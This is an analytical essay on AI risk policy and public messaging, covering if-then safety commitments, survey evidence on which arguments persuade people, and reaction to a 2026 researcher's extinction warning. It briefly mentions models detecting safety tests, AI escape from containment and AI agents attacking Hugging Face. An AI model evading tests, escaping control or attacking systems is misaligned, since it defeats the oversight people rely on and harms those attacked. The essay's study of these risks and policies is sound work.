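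An if-then commitment connects the two bases because people can test for the "if" in a real model, while the "then" can be as drastic as stopping development. A sceptic can agree to it without giving up much, since a company that never builds the dangerous ability never has to pay for the protection. Someone who expects superintelligence gets an agreement that may take effect before a catastrophe and doesn't depend on passing a new law in a crisis.

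They will still disagree about where to put the trigger. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every *d* months, and people need *t* months to test a model, agree on the result and put the protections in place. The trigger must be below the dangerous level by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). If the response takes six months and the ability doubles every three, the trigger has to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles once a year, the trigger can be at about 71% of that level. So an if-then rule still depends on a forecast, though only of the next few months. This calculation also assumes that growth is steady, and a sudden jump could take a model past both levels at once.

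Another weakness is that companies have written most of these commitments themselves. SB 53 makes large developers publish their thresholds and comply with their own plans, but it lets them change the plans if they publish a justification. KQED reported in July that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines. A commitment offers little protection if a company can withdraw it once it applies and becomes expensive to keep.

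Tests can also fail, particularly if a model detects them, so a company might rely on its expectations instead. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. Relying on expectations makes the rule take effect sooner, but outsiders can check a test result more easily than a company's expectations. A stronger rule would let an independent body run the tests and require the company to keep its promise until a regulator agreed to a change.

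### Which measures need which basis?

Many useful measures don't require lawmakers to choose between the two bases. Others have a strong justification from only one of them.

| Measure | Reason based on present capabilities | Reason based on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Helps companies and victims prevent a repeat | May reveal dangerous tendencies while systems are still weak |
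| Independent audits and whistleblower protection | Uncover carelessness and false claims | Show outsiders what companies are building |
| Secure test environments and model weights | Prevent break-ins and theft | Make escape harder, at least for weaker systems |
| If-then commitments | Match protections to tested abilities | Can require a halt before a catastrophe |
| Faster software repairs, backups and vaccine production | Limit harm from attacks that are already possible | Little, beyond buying time |
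| Controls on narrow but dangerous tools | Restrict misuse, whatever a tool's size | Little, because such tools are not general |
| Global cap on computing power, or a ban on superintelligence | Little, because smaller models can already do harm | Prevents the danger at its source |

Lawmakers could start with the first four measures without settling when superintelligence will arrive. Those measures would be harder to combine with the others if resilience came to depend on ever better AI. Researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of advanced models. People concerned about present attacks may want defenders to have the strongest models as soon as possible, while people trying to prevent superintelligence would rather companies did not build them.

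## Which version persuades people, and does one crowd out the other?

A campaigner who wants a law requiring companies to report AI incidents could tell voters about the break-in at Hugging Face, or warn them that superintelligence might kill everyone. The break-in may persuade more people, even if the risk of extinction is the reason she wants the law. She can use a poll to find out which message works, but not which one she can honestly use. She might also worry that a public that hears constantly about extinction will lose interest in jobs and privacy, which could happen even if the message is both effective and honest.

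### Which arguments change people's minds?

In 2024 Nathan Young and a co-author tested AI Impacts' ten arguments on about 570 Americans (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, and estimates overall averaged 24%.

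The arguments that raised estimates most were about people or events getting out of control, such as newly powerful groups choosing futures that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous tools, and change too fast to steer. Arguments about AI as a hostile agent or a rival species did less well. This is mildly encouraging for making the case without assuming agency, but only about 45 people saw each argument. Young and his co-author also included a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. A reader suggested that they may have meant it was a good argument about music. Even so, small differences between the real arguments probably mean little.

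The appeal to expert opinion, which put the typical expert's estimate of the risk somewhere between 0.4% and 5%, did worst. Another reader pointed out that anyone who started above 5% had good reason to come down. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Using these newer figures might help a little, but it wouldn't raise the estimate of someone who began at 24%.

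Objections made a large difference. In a first, smaller poll that presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

A longer discussion may be more persuasive. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence threatens extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none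 raised their estimates and two lowered them.

So the full argument from superintelligence can move newcomers even when they hear objections. But these people chose to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Nobody heard a talk about present systems for comparison, so we can't tell from this event which case is more persuasive.

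### What makes people want to act?

People can believe that a danger is real and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages.

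Messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what they can connect with their own lives.

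This is the best direct comparison of the two kinds of message, but its method makes people choose, so one theme has to come last even if most people find it moving. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57% who worried about jobs in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Even the most compelling theme may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

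The test also took place before AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The research company Engagious was testing messages when the details came out, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer struck them as implausible.

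Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing Hugging Face, and only then raising future catastrophes and proposing specific rules. On this advice, campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and extinction, because talking about present harms makes warnings about the future believable.

The evidence for this is weak. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and other parts of the script also changed between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that AI danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The story may also persuade people more than it should if they forget that the step from the attack to a catastrophe is a forecast.

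### Should people say what they really fear?

Soares (2025) thinks that people who expect a catastrophe from superintelligence too often talk about something milder. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and said this could start within three years.

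He advises speakers not to seem ashamed of a belief, because listeners notice and treat the belief as shameful. But he is mainly concerned with what speakers say, and he says they can be both frank and polite. His evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This suggests that serious people will listen to the argument. It is weaker evidence that legislators will vote for anything, since no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

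Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, drew opposite lessons from it. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. By his account, the bill that reached the governor did little more than require annual safety reports. The friend concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because even this bill was slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry competing with China. He thought they had never understood what the danger was supposed to be, and that asking for annual reports suggested that the bill's supporters didn't believe in it either.

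He accepts that the veto fits both explanations. The friend later told him that the book's endorsements were changing their view of what people in Washington would accept, but the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder. The frankness that worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter argued that a stronger bill would have had less chance of passing, and asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill hardly would have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had also expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass, but thought it would improve the public conversation. So they disagree partly about what a bill is for. The commenter also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.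 If so, people who spoke frankly in 2025 may have been well received mainly because of their timing.

Others pointed out that being frank doesn't require everyone to give the same message. Someone who thinks there is a real risk of extinction, but doesn't expect everyone to die, should say that. Another commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at around 25%, said he couldn't honestly just tell people that AI development should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without considering what might replace it.

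The most practical reply came from someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The commenter had expected supporters who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start to care about animals, but this didn't happen. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction at the centre of everything it does.

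One group's experience can't overturn a survey of 1,063 people, but the two may be compatible. Someone moved by a message about jobs has good reason to join a campaign about jobs but much less reason to join one about extinction.

### What happens when the audience fixes the stated problem?

Suppose an advocate fears an AI with goals of its own but tells a senator only that terrorists might use chatbots to make a pathogen. The senator gets a law passed that makes chatbots refuse such requests and makes laboratories check their customers, and she believes she has dealt with the danger. The advocate must then either drop the subject or explain that pathogens were never the main problem. Soares warns that this approach uses up credibility. He also thinks it can discourage a politician who has begun to worry about superintelligence, because the experts don't seem to share the worry.

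An advocate can also lose the argument over a premise she doesn't need. If she talks only about mass unemployment and unemployment stays low, her audience may conclude that AI is safe.

The same drawbacks apply in the other direction. Someone worried mainly about surveillance might warn about extinction to get attention, and lawmakers might respond by restricting the largest models without regulating surveillance cameras.

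People don't have to begin with their greatest fear. A parent who worries about both extinction and chatbots harming children can honestly start with the children. But if she wouldn't be satisfied with her listener solving only that problem, she should mention the rest at some point, as the script that Engagious recommends does. A script that stopped after jobs and children would probably be more popular, but it would hide the reason for the campaign if the speaker's main fear is extinction.

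### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics have made this charge for years. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Ball (2026) makes the complaint in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Some critics add that the distraction suits AI companies.

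Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

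Everyone then rated several dangers. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential threats than in the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
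| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential danger seem more credible, and they didn't consistently make immediate harm seem less serious. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, whose figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely there. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than existential ones.

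*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result as support for the broader claim that worrying about one danger from AI usually makes people worry more about the others. The rise of 0.18 points in Study 1 fits that claim, but the smaller rise in Study 3 wasn't significant. A safer conclusion is that reading about extinction leaves people's other worries roughly unchanged.

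That answers the charge only for readers. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't spend all of it on both, and a legislative committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence has one less day for a hearing on deepfakes. To find this kind of displacement, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and laws from before and after extinction became a prominent subject. Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to do that. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas critics are complaining about years of coverage.

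Experts may also talk about different risks from those the public worries about. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, existential risk accounted for about 11% of the conclusions they extracted, jobs for about 6% and human relationships for about 5%. One podcast can't represent the whole debate, and these figures don't show that guests would have said more about jobs if they had said less about existential risk. But a critic who follows such discussions could reasonably feel that extinction gets too much attention, even though most of the public is thinking about something else.

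### Can both camps support one policy?

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would reconcile the two camps by treating present harms as part of the existential danger. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who both work on AI policy, have proposed an approach that requires less agreement. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a practical measure without settling their disagreement about the reasons for it. For example, two neighbours might both want a speed limit on their street, one because she has small children and the other because traffic noise keeps him awake.

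Both camps have a reason to want mandatory incident reporting. The overlap can extend well beyond such measures, as in Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which objects to giving private companies so much power over the future whether or not AI causes extinction. A little evidence suggests that the public thinks this way too. In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

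People who agree in this way can also be candid, because nobody has to pretend to hold the other side's reasons. The advocate who told the senator only about pathogens was less candid.

People who support a policy for different reasons can disagree when somebody proposes to change it. When California's legislature narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 to those that result in actual harm, a supporter who cared mainly about victims lost very little, but one who wanted warnings from near misses lost much of what made the law worthwhile. Someone who wants a global cap on computing power will eventually have to argue about superintelligence.

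### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Two days later, more than 150 million people had viewed Coxon's post, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

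Trippenbach and colleagues had found extinction to be the least compelling of their themes, so the size of the response needs explaining. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had given similar warnings before. Forlini suggests that Hugging Face had supplied a concrete example of AI going wrong, and that people were already anxious about jobs and data centres. That matches what Engagious had found in its focus groups a few weeks earlier. Forlini also thinks Coxon's confidence and Hubinger's quick agreement helped, which gives Soares some support. But viewing something is weaker evidence of support than signing a petition, because people also look at things they think are ridiculous.

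Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's accusation that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. Many people suspected a marketing stunt because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his own shares. Alexander adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried. These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but they don't show that the warnings are correct. Marcus, who defended Coxon against false stories about his career, thought some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculation.

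Even an honest estimate can mislead. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher who says "10%" may mean little more than that the technology is unprecedented and the uncertainty enormous. Outsiders hear it more as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who give such figures in public should explain how they reached them and how much they might change.

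The most common complaint was that Coxon had given people nothing to do. Forlini wrote that he offered no proof, no examples of negligence and no proposed law, and that his main appeal was to other researchers. She still thought he had made it easier for other insiders to speak. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear that would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini's criticism exposes a gap in Soares's advice, because a speaker can be entirely frank about a danger and still leave the audience frightened with nothing to do. The Engagious script ends with specific rules, which even conservatives who distrusted regulation in general were grudgingly willing to accept.

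Reaction in Washington was mixed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Nobody has measured whether concern about jobs or privacy fell that month. In Axios's view, the bigger political risk was that Americans had begun to turn against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them had heard any estimate of the chance of extinction.
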